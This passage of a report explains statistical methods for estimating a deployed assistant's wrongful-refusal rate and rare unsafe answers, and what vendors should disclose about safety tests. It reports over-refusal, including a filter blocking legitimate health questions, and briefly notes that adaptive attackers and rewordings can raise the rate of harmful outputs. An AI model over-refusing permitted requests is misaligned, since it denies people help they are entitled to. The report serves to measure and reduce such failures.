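*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) found that estimating each group separately can narrow the intervals considerably when the grader or the model performs differently across groups. The insurer should use this version anyway, since its sample overrepresents health. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) also estimates each group separately, but it models the grader's error rates and keeps them within ranges that the human labels support. The stratified version of this method had up to about 30% less squared error than the best alternative tested, and the gains were largest when labels were scarce.

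A simpler method may capture most of the benefit. Liu and colleagues sorted responses into ten groups by machine score, had people grade a proportional sample of each group, and averaged the human grades, weighting each group by its true size. After that, the best possible linear correction reduced squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Their data covered people's preferences between responses and whether citations supported answers, so the exact figures may not hold for refusals. If the grader only outputs yes or no, the insurer can split each category into flagged and unflagged responses. Every response in a group then has the same machine grade, so PPI makes no further correction.

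Chen and colleagues prove that PPI gives a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. In the health example, Rogan–Gladen gives 22.3% with a margin of 2.5 points, so the difference is slight. The choice depends more on where the human grades come from. PPI needs them to be a random sample of the responses under study. If the graded responses come from last year's assistant, which refused less often, PPI is biased, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows. Rogan–Gladen still works as long as the grader correctly identifies refusals and other responses at the same rates as before.

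Whichever method it uses, the insurer should apply a correction even if the grader seems excellent. In one of Arawjo's simulations, an uncorrected test falsely detected a difference between two systems about 37% of the time, instead of the expected 5%, even though the grader's chance-corrected agreement with people was 0.81.

### When to pool published and local results

The vendor's results are free, and adding them to the local ones would narrow the interval. Combining them is valid only if both measure the same rate, so the insurer has to decide for each category whether they do.

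The vendor found 0 refusals in 100 administrative requests, which is consistent with the 1 in 312 found locally. Pooling the results gives 1 in 412, or 0.24%, and lowers the upper Wilson limit from 1.8% to 1.4%. The agreement is only weak support for pooling because the vendor tested so few administrative prompts. The paired test supports it better, since neither configuration refused any of the 500 administrative requests.

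On health, the vendor's refusal rate (6 in 300) and the local one (55 in 276) differ by about seven standard errors. Pooling them would give 10.6%, or 1,800 refusals a month, which matches neither the vendor's test nor the insurer's website. The insurer should use only its own figure.

On distress, the vendor's 30 in 600 is compatible with the local 1 in 12, but the local sample is so small that a wide range of other rates would be too. The paired test again gives some support for pooling, and whether you pool makes little difference to the overall rate because distress is only 1% of requests.

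The insurer's own paired test is a better source to borrow from than the vendor's results. In that test, the insurer's configuration refused 0 of 500 administrative requests, 20 of 100 health requests and 6 of 100 distress requests. If the configuration has not changed and the test drew its requests in the same way, the insurer can count these results in full. The combined estimate is then 3.6%, with an approximate interval of 2.8% to 4.3%, and the upper Wilson limit for administrative requests falls to 0.7%.

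Pooling does not have to be all or nothing. A power prior, a method that medical statisticians use to bring earlier trials into a new analysis, counts each old result as a fraction *a* of a new one. Formally, it raises the likelihood of the old data to the power *a*. If the old data have *x*₀ refusals in *n*₀ responses and the new data have *x* in *n*, the estimate is roughly

(*a* × *x*₀ + *x*) / (*a* × *n*₀ + *n*)

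An *a* of 0 ignores the vendor and an *a* of 1 pools in full. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the best value for predicting new data. For a single rate it is

*a* = 1 / (2*n*₀*D* + 1)

*D* measures how far the old rate *p*₀ is from the new rate *p*:

*D* = *p*₀ ln(*p*₀/*p*) + (1 − *p*₀) ln((1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*))

For health, with rates of 2% and 19.9%, *D* is 0.152 and *a* is 0.011, so the vendor's 300 results are worth about three local ones. However many prompts the vendor tested, its results could never be worth more than 1/(2*D*), or 3.3, local ones. This supports the decision to drop them.

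The argument for discounting is that it gradually reduces the influence of the vendor's results as the two settings diverge, so the estimate for a borderline category does not depend on a single decision about whether to accept or reject those results. Reznik also shows that discounting a whole dataset works better than using part of it at full weight, and that doubling the best value of *a* does little harm.

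*D* is hard to estimate because it depends on the local rate, which the insurer is still trying to learn. If the local rate for distress is 8.3%, as in the sample of 12, the vendor's 600 results are worth about 54 local ones. If it is 6%, as in the paired test, they are worth about 280. A firm can only guess at *D* until it has enough local data to estimate it well, and by then it has little need for the published results.

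Estimating *a* from the data does not fully solve this. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that when *a* has its own prior, the method discounts the old data even if they agree perfectly with the new. Reznik argues that this wastes good data. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) proves that with enough data, *a* goes to zero if there is any discrepancy. Reznik argues that this is harmless, since a tiny fraction of a very large dataset still provides useful information. Another approach, which *From priors to performance* (2026) reviews, mixes a prior based on the old data with a vague one and uses the new data to update the weight between them.

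A fixed *a* is enough for the insurer. It should choose the value before grading, so that it can't pick the one with the most convenient result, and also report the results for *a* = 0 and *a* = 1. Changing *a* from 0 to 1 for administrative requests changes the overall estimate by only 0.06 points. Most of the refusals are in health, where the insurer has to rely on its own data anyway.

### Repeated answers and shared conversations

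All these intervals assume that the graded responses are independent. Running a prompt several times adds some information, because a model may answer on one attempt and refuse on the next, but it adds less than the same number of independent responses would. The same is true of repeated grades from one model.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models name individual people, gave each of four models 120 prompts five times, for 2,400 responses. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.258. The correction for clustered prompts is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of responses per prompt (here 20) and *ρ* is the correlation between them. It gives a variance 5.9 times what it would have been with independent responses, so the 2,400 responses provided as much information as 407 independent ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications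 to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that intervals widen by the square root of the variance factor, so an interval that ignored the clustering would have been less than half as wide as it should be.

If the insurer has more requests available, it should grade new ones instead of repeating old ones. Repeats make sense when requests are scarce, as those involving distress may be. When it repeats requests, the insurer should record a refusal rate for each prompt and treat the prompt as the unit of analysis. Kaur cites the system card for Claude 2, an old Anthropic model, which did not publish such rates. It reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal, and that one of the four did so in only about half of the sampled responses. A reader can calculate the share of prompts that sometimes failed, but not the share of responses that did, which is what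 users experience.

The same correction applies to requests from the same conversation. If the 276 health responses came from 92 conversations with three responses each, and the correlation within a conversation were 0.3, the variance would rise by a factor of 1.6. The 276 responses would then give about as much information as 172 independent ones, and the normal interval for the overall rate would widen from 2.8–4.7% to 2.6–4.9%.

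Clustering should matter little for the insurer, which samples individual requests. If it draws 276 at random from a month's 17,000 health requests, only four or five pairs are likely to come from the same conversation. Clustering matters much more when staff grade whole conversations turn by turn. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) examined 11,639 pairs of turns from 202 conversations and found that ignoring the links between turns substantially increased the rate of false findings.

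When the correlation is unknown, the insurer can calculate the standard error directly from the clusters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formula for a simple average:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/*n*²) × sum of (*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)(*y*ⱼ − *ȳ*)

*y* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, *ȳ* is the average, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different responses in the same cluster. If refusals tend to occur together within clusters, the sum is positive and the variance grows. The insurer should apply the formula within each category before weighting. The insurer also needs a reasonable number of clusters, since 276 responses from five very long conversations would give an unreliable standard error by any method.

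## Putting limits on rare harms

The insurer has thousands of wrongful refusals a month, so a few hundred graded responses can give a useful estimate of how common they are. Unsafe answers are usually much rarer. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT gave unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 responses. At that rate, a random sample of 600 responses would have about a 2% chance of containing even one.

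Rates this small are easier to judge as monthly counts. The insurer receives about 100,000 requests a month, so a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 would mean about four unsafe answers a month, or 44 a year. The insurer's own rate could be very different from ChatGPT's. Even if unsafe answers averaged one a month, 37% of months would have none by chance, so a month without an incident is weak evidence that the problem has gone away.

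### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the insurer replays 1,000 randomly chosen requests and finds no unsafe answers. If the true rate is *p* and the requests are independent, the chance of a clean result on *n* requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which Kaur credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 1,000 requests with no unsafe answers, the limit is 0.3%, or 300 unsafe answers a month. Lowering it to three a month would take 100,000 clean results. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 if the test finds one unsafe answer and 6.3 if it finds two.

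The limit applies only to the kind of request the insurer sampled. If the insurer tested 1,000 harmful requests typical of those it receives, and the model handled them all safely, the limit would be 0.3% of harmful requests. At 100 harmful requests a month, that is at most about one unsafe answer every three months. But the insurer would need ten months to collect 1,000 harmful requests, and a vendor's harmful prompts may not be typical of the ones the insurer receives.

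An overall limit can also hide a high rate of unsafe answers in one category. Only about ten of the 1,000 random requests would involve distress. Ten safe answers would still be compatible with the model answering 26% of distress requests unsafely, or 260 a month.

The requests also have to be independent draws from the workload. If the 1,000 prompts were 40 groups of 25 variants, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would count as about 294 independent prompts after the correction for clustering, and the limit would rise from 0.3% to about 1%. Kaur considers this correction a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the clustering for the final figure. Ignoring positive correlation always makes the limit too low, because the correlation makes a clean result more likely at a given failure rate.

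If the grader catches only 80% of unsafe answers, the limit on them after 1,000 clean results rises from 300 a month to 375. Staff can remove its false alarms by reading the flagged responses, as they would for refusals.

### How much evidence a clean result provides

The rule of three gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean test. Kaur asks a different question, which is how strongly a clean result favors a safer model over a more dangerous one. Let *p* be the more dangerous model's harm rate and *r* × *p* the safer model's, with *r* between 0 and 1. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result from the more dangerous model divided by the chance from the safer one:

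likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]ⁿ

The odds after the test that the model is the more dangerous one equal the odds before the test times this ratio. Kaur sets *r* at 0.5 because the most common improvement claimed in safety reports is a halving of harm. The table shows the results for 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench attack benchmark, if the two models seem equally likely beforehand.

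| Higher harm rate | Chance of a clean result at that rate | Chance at half that rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the higher rate after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 0.97 | 49% |

At a failure rate of 1%, the more dangerous model would almost always fail at least once, so a clean result is strong evidence that the model tested is not the more dangerous one. At 0.01%, both models would usually pass, so a clean result barely changes the odds. On Kaur's logarithmic scale of evidence, one failure in 520 prompts at that rate carries about 26 times as much weight as none.

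The same formula gives the lowest harm rate for which a test of feasible size provides a chosen amount of evidence. If a clean result must multiply the odds by *τ* or less, then

lowest rate ≈ −ln *τ* / (*n* × (1 − *r*))

With 100,000 tests, *r* = 0.5 and a modest standard of halving the odds (*τ* = 0.5), this comes to about 1.4 in 100,000. So even 100,000 clean tests could not halve the odds that the insurer gets one unsafe answer a month rather than one every two months.

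A higher standard requires more tests. Kaur derives the standard, *τ*, from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe, the test should cut the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of 100. At a harm rate of 0.01%, that takes 92,097 tests with no harmful results.

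The figure of 1.4 in 100,000 depends somewhat on Kaur's settings. Rates that differ only by a factor of two are hard to tell apart. If the safer model never failed, the figure would fall to 0.7 in 100,000, which is still beyond most firms' testing budgets.

Kaur's limit is much less restrictive for tests that are better at provoking failures. In one hypothetical example, a test provokes a failure in 90% of trials on dangerous models and 10% of trials on acceptable ones, so a single trial without a failure cuts the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of nine. An evaluator has to know both percentages to use such a test. Kaur notes that laboratories almost never report the percentage for dangerous models, though they could measure it on a model known to have the fault.

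### Rare responses to a known prompt

If a model gives one unsafe answer in 100,000 requests, every request might carry a tiny risk, or one request in 100,000 might produce an unsafe answer nearly every time. Researchers have developed separate methods for the first case, rare responses, and the second, rare prompts.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful response to a particular prompt. Testing each prompt once can miss rare harmful responses. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, answered each of 313 harmful requests once, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

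To avoid generating so many responses, they use importance sampling. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. The correction is the density ratio from reweighting, applied to responses instead of prompts:

estimate = average of [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the real model gives response *x*, *q*(*x*) is the probability that the altered copy does, and *h*(*x*) is 1 if the grader judges the response harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the real model answers a prompt harmfully once in 10,000 times and the copy does so once in 10. Suppose also that each harmful response is 1,000 times as likely from the copy. A sample of 500 responses from the copy would contain about 50 harmful ones, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500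 responses from the real model would probably contain no harmful ones.

On small open-weight models, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The comparison used 10,000 ordinary responses per prompt, enough to produce one harmful answer on average if the true rate is 1 in 10,000. That was too few to confirm the method's estimates of much lower rates.

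A later test was less favorable to importance sampling. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 responses per run. Averaged over five runs, the importance-sampling estimates for three categories of harm were off by 31%, 44% and 129%, compared with 14%, 16% and 26% for their method. However, these harms were not very rare, occurring in between 0.25% and 3.8% of responses. The average of five ordinary samples of the same size would typically have been off by about 9%, 7% and 28%, so neither method had a clear advantage over ordinary sampling. Such methods are worth using only for harms that ordinary sampling would seldom find.

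Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that long responses make importance sampling less stable. A response's weight is the product of one ratio for each token, so small differences compound. If every ratio in a 500-token response were 1.01, the weight would be about 145, and a few such responses could dominate the estimate. Their method estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, but only on two small models and for artificial events such as the appearance of particular tokens. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 95% of its estimates on the smaller model were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability.

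An accurate estimate for one prompt may not hold for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 7 million with the original wording and 1 in 700 with the worst rewording.

The method also requires access to the model's weights, so the insurer could not use it on a model it reaches through an API. It could still take a few of its most worrying requests, such as a question about maximum doses from a member who sounds suicidal, and send each one 3,000 times. If none of the responses to a request were unsafe, the rule of three would put the rate of unsafe responses to that exact request below 0.1%. Repeated responses count as independent draws here because the estimate concerns only one prompt.

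### Rare prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study the prompts that a small test is likely to miss. They call the chance that a prompt produces a given behavior its elicitation probability. From the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test, they forecast the highest one in a much larger set of prompts. They fit a straight line to those ten values and extend it:

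ln(share of prompts at or above this score) = *a* × score + *b*

score = −ln(−ln(elicitation probability))

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts this pattern for the highest values of many distributions. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. If the line passes through both points, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent of the highest probability by two-thirds, from −4 for 1,000 prompts to −2.67 for 10,000 and −1.78 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would therefore have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%, although the 1,000-prompt test would almost certainly have produced no failures.

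When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast misuse across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, some as small as 100 prompts, the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

The insurer would probably care more about the chance of at least one unsafe answer in a month. With *e* for each request's elicitation probability, that chance is

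1 − (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂) … (1 − *e*ₙ)

Forecasts of this quantity from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. They are too imprecise for planning, but they could distinguish a harm likely to occur monthly from one likely to occur once in a lifetime.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful text, which is quick to calculate but ignores other equally harmful answers. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole responses. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

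An API customer would usually have to sample whole responses too. With 100 responses per prompt, a prompt that fails once in 1,000 times would show no failures about 90% of the time. If fewer than ten prompts show any failures, there are too few points to fit the line. Importance sampling could supply the missing probabilities for an open-weight model. Angell and colleagues used it on 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests and predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. But the split was random, so rewordings of the same request would usually have ended up in both groups. The result therefore shows that the forecast can extend to new wordings, but doesn't show whether it can extend to new subjects.

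Another approach needs only API access. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) measured how often artificial prompts cause runaway responses of 20,000 tokens or more. The researchers tested a batch of prompts, kept the 10% with the most extreme responses, generated similar prompts and repeated the process. Using at most 3,700 evaluations per model, they estimated rates of 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both at high reasoning settings. Changing the source of the prompts changed some estimates for other models by up to a factor of 100, and the researchers say the figures do not estimate how common the behavior is in real use. The insurer could not easily apply this method to its own traffic, because the method requires a formula that generates prompts with known probabilities.

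### Oversampling suspicious requests

To estimate how many answers in its own traffic are unsafe, the insurer can oversample suspicious requests and then weight the results to correct for the oversampling, as Pinterest does for content that breaks its rules. A risk score or a list of keywords can identify the suspicious requests.

Suppose 2,000 of the month's 100,000 requests look suspicious, and the insurer can grade 2,000 responses in total.

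| Group | Requests | Graded | Unsafe answers found | Weight | Estimated unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Other | 98,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 98 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10 | | 20 |

The estimate is 20 unsafe answers a month, or 0.02%. Without the weights, the insurer would have reported 10 in 2,000, or 0.5%. If the true number is 20, a simple random sample of 2,000 would have had a two-in-three chance of finding no unsafe answers.

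However, the upper limit is much higher than 20. Finding no unsafe answers in a check of 1,000 of the other 98,000 requests still allows a rate of up to 0.3% among them, or 294 unsafe answers. The limit for the whole workload is therefore a little over 300, while a random sample of 2,000 with no unsafe answers would have given a limit of 150. Oversampling helps the insurer find unsafe answers and learn what causes them, but the estimate is precise only if few of them come from requests that looked harmless. To lower the limit, the insurer has to check more of those requests. If a machine grader checked 30,000 of them and staff confirmed no unsafe answers, the limit for that group would fall to about ten a month, plus an allowance for what the grader misses.

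A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues found that moderate oversampling narrowed the interval by about 46%. When they made the score less accurate, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the estimate, but the interval widened by up to 63%. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) points out that the best sampling plan depends on labels nobody has yet, so no score can be perfect.

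The large weights also mean that one grading mistake can change the estimate a lot. A single answer graded unsafe among the 1,000 other requests would have raised the insurer's estimate from 20 to 118. When Pinterest's figures change unexpectedly, experts recheck the items with the most influence before the company accepts the change as real, and the insurer should do the same.

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million, so Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling for future versions of replay. They have not yet reported how well it works for this purpose.

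### Attackers and unfamiliar requests

All these methods estimate risk for a fixed source of requests, but an attacker can change tactics after each refusal. If a model fails once in 10,000 attempts, most members will never see a failure. Someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of seeing at least one, and someone who learns from the refusals will probably need fewer attempts. Jones and colleagues studied only adversaries who do not adapt.

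The methods also cannot cover kinds of request that are missing from the record, such as requests to file a claim if the assistant could not file claims before. Williams and colleagues warn that old conversations may not reveal rare risks that come with a model's new abilities.

An audit can miss a new kind of harm even when it is in the record. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would recognize a new kind of misbehavior once it appeared ten times. With about 700,000 responses, they could count on finding only kinds that occurred at least 2.9 times per 100,000 responses. If they had known what to look for and found no cases, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of about 0.4 per 100,000.

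Kaur argues that when a harm is too rare for a clean test to be informative, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks. The insurer, for example, could show that its system makes a particular harm impossible. If the software lets the assistant open only the records of the member who is logged in, the assistant cannot disclose another member's records, whatever the user asks.

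## What vendors would need to disclose

Several of the insurer's difficulties come from lacking information that its vendor already has. The vendor knows how it chose its test prompts, how many of each kind it tested, which ones the model refused and which settings it used. Some of these details would help a customer far more than others.

### What each disclosure makes possible

| Disclosure | What a customer can do with it |
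|---|---|
| Mix of the test | See how far the test is from its own workload, and calculate the effective sample size |
| Results with counts by category | Reweight the results and attach an interval |
| Results for crossed categories, such as topic by language | Reweight when its workload differs from the test in both respects |
| Result for each prompt, with descriptive features | Define its own categories, allow for related prompts and compare two models prompt by prompt |
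| The prompts and responses | Weight single prompts, regrade the responses and rerun the test in its own configuration |
| Sampling procedure | Judge what traffic the results represent, and undo deliberate selection |
| Exact configuration | Reproduce the vendor's side of a paired test |
| Grader's measured error rates | Correct the published rate for grading mistakes |

The first five rows are ordered from least to most useful. A vendor can describe its sampling procedure, configuration and grader errors in a page or two, and a customer needs them to interpret any of the other disclosures.

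Vendors would probably help customers most, for the least effort, by publishing counts by category. The insurer's three refusal counts, for example, replace a range of 0.06% to 29.5% with an estimate of 0.39%, though its margin for sampling error is wide. Counts are better than percentages because a customer can add them to form broader categories and calculate an interval from them.

Separate tables for topic and language do not show the refusal rate for each combination of the two. Suppose a vendor tests 100 prompts in each of four groups: health questions in English, health questions in Spanish, billing questions in English and billing questions in Spanish. The model refuses 10% of the prompts on each topic and 10% of the prompts in each language. The rate for health questions in Spanish could still be anything from 0% to 20%. At the upper end, all 20 health refusals are in Spanish and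 all 20 billing refusals are in English. A customer with mostly Spanish-speaking patients would need the vendor to publish the rate for each combination.

A table that breaks results down by several categories at once grows quickly. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 cover 16 policy areas and seven languages, which make 112 combinations, and some of these may contain few prompts. If a vendor published a result for each prompt, it would not have to choose a table in advance. It could list each prompt's topic, language, length and number of turns, whether the prompt came from the same scenario as another, and whether the model or a filter refused it. Customers could then group the results as they liked without seeing the prompts.

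Results for each prompt also allow better statistics. NIST, the US government's standards institute, applied a type of regression called a generalized linear mixed model to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. In many cases, this measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The method can account for each question's difficulty, but only if it has results for each question.

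Item-level results can also expose faults in the test itself. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, gives the example of a simple deduction test. A model reads that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and must work out what Emily fears. The researchers grouped about 1,000 such questions by the pattern of models' successes and failures. The groups largely matched the correct answers, with questions whose answer was "sheep" in one group and those whose answer was "wolf" in another. Scores therefore depended partly on which animal a model tended to name, not only on its ability to reason. A safety test could have a similar fault if a model refused every prompt that named a drug, whatever the question.

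If vendors disclosed the benchmark prompts, a customer could check whether they resemble its own requests and run them through its own system. The customer could also apply its own definition of failure if vendors disclosed the responses too.

No amount of detail about the results can replace an account of how the vendor selected the prompts. Suppose a vendor builds a test from 25,500 recorded requests. It keeps all 500 that an earlier model failed, and 500 of the 25,000 that the earlier model handled well, or one in 50. The new model fails 100 of the difficult prompts and one of the ordinary ones, for a published failure rate of 10.1%. A customer that knows about the selection can count each ordinary result 50 times:

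(100 + 50 × 1) / 25,500 = 0.59%

This estimated rate on the original requests is about a seventeenth of the published figure. A single response accounts for a third of it, so the vendor should have tested a larger number of ordinary requests. But the customer can see that problem only because it knows the selection rate, which a vendor could disclose by adding one sentence to a system card.

The grader's error rates matter most when failures are rare, since false alarms can then outnumber real failures. Vendors should report these rates for each category, because a grader may be reliable in one but not another.

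### Objections to disclosure

If a vendor publishes its prompts, later models may learn them in training and score well without behaving any better. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), therefore recommends keeping some test data private. Holding back only a few prompts would not be enough, because developers can generate similar training examples from the prompts they have seen. The position paper on item-level data argues that publishing prompts makes it easier for developers to remove them from training data and lets outsiders check whether they did. It also accepts keeping some test sets private, limiting access to verified users, or releasing data after an embargo. The risk of contamination could justify withholding prompts and responses, but not a table of counts, because a model cannot learn a test from one.

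Attackers could use a list of harmful prompts that worked. ISED recommends sending such findings only to trusted parties, such as the model's developer or a government institute, and giving the public a general description. Even counts might help an attacker slightly by showing which subjects a model handles worst, but developers already publish unsafe answer rates by subject. Disclosing wrongful refusals is much less dangerous because the prompts are legitimate. A vendor that worries about misuse could therefore release full results for legitimate prompts and only counts for harmful ones.

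Privacy is a stronger objection when the prompts come from real conversations, because a message can identify its writer even if it contains no name. The NIST draft *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) points out that harm can occur before publication, because staff who compile the data may be able to identify people in it. Reporting only totals avoids most of this risk. The risk returns if some categories are so narrow that they contain only a few people, but the vendor can merge those categories.

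Vendors may also want to keep business information from competitors. Amironesei and Dunietz note that details of a dataset could reveal products in development. This is a weak reason to hide the mix of prompts in a safety test, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish so much about what people use their products for. It is a better reason to keep a filter's workings secret, but a customer needs to know only whether the filter was on and how often it intervened. Vendors can share anything more sensitive under a confidentiality agreement. Amironesei and Dunietz expect documents for customers to be more complete than documents for the public.

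The last objection is that disclosure takes work. As the position paper observes, a vendor has already generated the responses, so it can release the results without running the test again. Someone still has to convert, check and upload the data, and Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that documentation can slow a release. This matters to companies that release models every few months. But once a vendor has written a program to produce a table of counts, it can reuse the program for the next model. Filling the gaps that such a table reveals would take more work. If the insurer's vendor published its counts, customers could see that it had tested only 100 administrative prompts, and some would ask for more.

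### Sharing results without sharing prompts

A vendor can keep its prompts private and publish a summary of their features. For dangerous subjects, ISED suggests that evaluators describe how they built and validated the dataset, give background information, and perhaps include some artificial examples. But customers can adjust only for the features the vendor chose to report. If the summary gives topic and language but not tone, customers can't tell whether the test included distressed or angry users.

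*NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a US program that tests models on data their developers have not seen. The program covers image analysis so far, so it provides no refusal rates, but it shows that a public body can run such a service.

Alternatively, the vendor could apply the customer's weights to its private results. The insurer would send the shares of administrative, health and distress requests in its workload and receive a weighted rate, its standard error and the effective sample size. To weight prompts individually, the insurer could send a classifier trained to recognize its own kind of request. The vendor would need to guard against customers extracting individual results. A customer that put all its weight on one prompt would learn whether the model refused it, and one that submitted two nearly identical sets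 of weights could learn the same from the difference between the two results. The vendor could reject weights with a small effective sample size and limit the number of calculations.

The customer would have to trust the vendor's arithmetic, and might not want to reveal its mix of business. A third party that held both the vendor's results and the customer's weights would solve both problems. According to NIST, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit. OpenMined develops software for running agreed calculations on data that the person requesting them cannot see, which is what this arrangement would require.

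The insurer would benefit most if the vendor tested the model in the insurer's own configuration. The vendor would run its private prompts through the insurer's system prompt, documents and filters, and return counts by category. The insurer would learn how its additions change the model's behavior, while the prompts stayed secret. In the example, the test should show that the insurer's filter blocks many legitimate health questions, if the vendor's health prompts are similar enough to the members' questions to trigger it. The insurer would still need its own paired test, because the mix and wording of the prompts would be the vendor's.

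Government buyers may be the first to get something similar. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, to support AI evaluation during procurement. A single insurer has less influence over a large vendor, but a group of insurers could ask for one test that represents them all.

Vendors can avoid secrecy problems by using public prompts. A vendor could run a public collection of conversations through its model, compare the failure rates with those in its private traffic, and publish the difference for each category. Customers could then run the same conversations through their own systems. OpenAI's comparison of WildChat with ChatGPT traffic shows how this could work, and a vendor with many customers in insurance or banking could make a similar comparison for each industry.

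A vendor could also publish a forecast of its production rates before every release and the measured rates afterwards, as OpenAI did in its replay study. After several releases, customers would know how far off the forecasts usually are. The vendor would have to commit in advance to publishing every result, because it could otherwise leave out its worst forecasts. The record would describe the vendor's traffic as a whole, so a customer with an unusual workload should rely on it less, even if the forecasts have been accurate.

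### What reporting schemes ask for today

None of the main schemes requires a vendor to tell its customers what share of its test prompts falls into each category, though some come close. The idea is older than today's chatbots.

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model. They proposed that developers describe their evaluation datasets, explain why they chose those datasets, and report results for separate groups and for combinations of groups. Their main concern was that a model might work well on average for men and for lighter-skinned people but badly for darker-skinned women. The same reasoning supports publishing a table of safety results for each combination of topic and language. Model cards are voluntary, and developers have adapted the format freely.

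In a 2023 article in *Science*, Ryan Burnell and colleagues urged researchers to break results down by the features of the problems and to release the result for each test instance. If the instances were suitably labeled, a reader could directly count how many problems of each kind a benchmark contains. The recommendation does not bind vendors. The position paper on item-level data repeats the call and introduces a repository of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models, built to show that such releases are feasible.

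Recent templates focus more on how evaluators ran a test. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, developers state how many items they used, whether these were the full test set and, if not, how they chose the subset. They also provide a sample item, the grader's prompt and the model versions tested. This is close to what a customer needs to know about sampling and configuration, but the standard covers only dangerous capabilities in chemistry and biology. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary format intended to make evaluations easier to reproduce and understand, and to hold evaluators accountable.

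*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines information about benchmarks, test runs and models in one public record. It traces every score through up to five levels, so a reader can follow an overall safety score down to a benchmark, a subcategory and a scoring rule. It takes run data from *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared format and collection of results that records the context of each score. Where the original source includes subcategory results, a customer could reweight them for their own workload. But evaluators can leave any field blank, and the system marks what is missing without giving a grade.

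ISED's guidance comes closest to recommending that evaluators disclose the mix of prompts. It recommends describing datasets in as much detail as is safe, including the kinds of questions and tasks, the languages and the date of creation. It also recommends disclosing the system prompt, the instructions to the grader and the extent of human checks. An evaluator could follow all these recommendations without reporting each topic's share of the prompts, such as 60% about distress.

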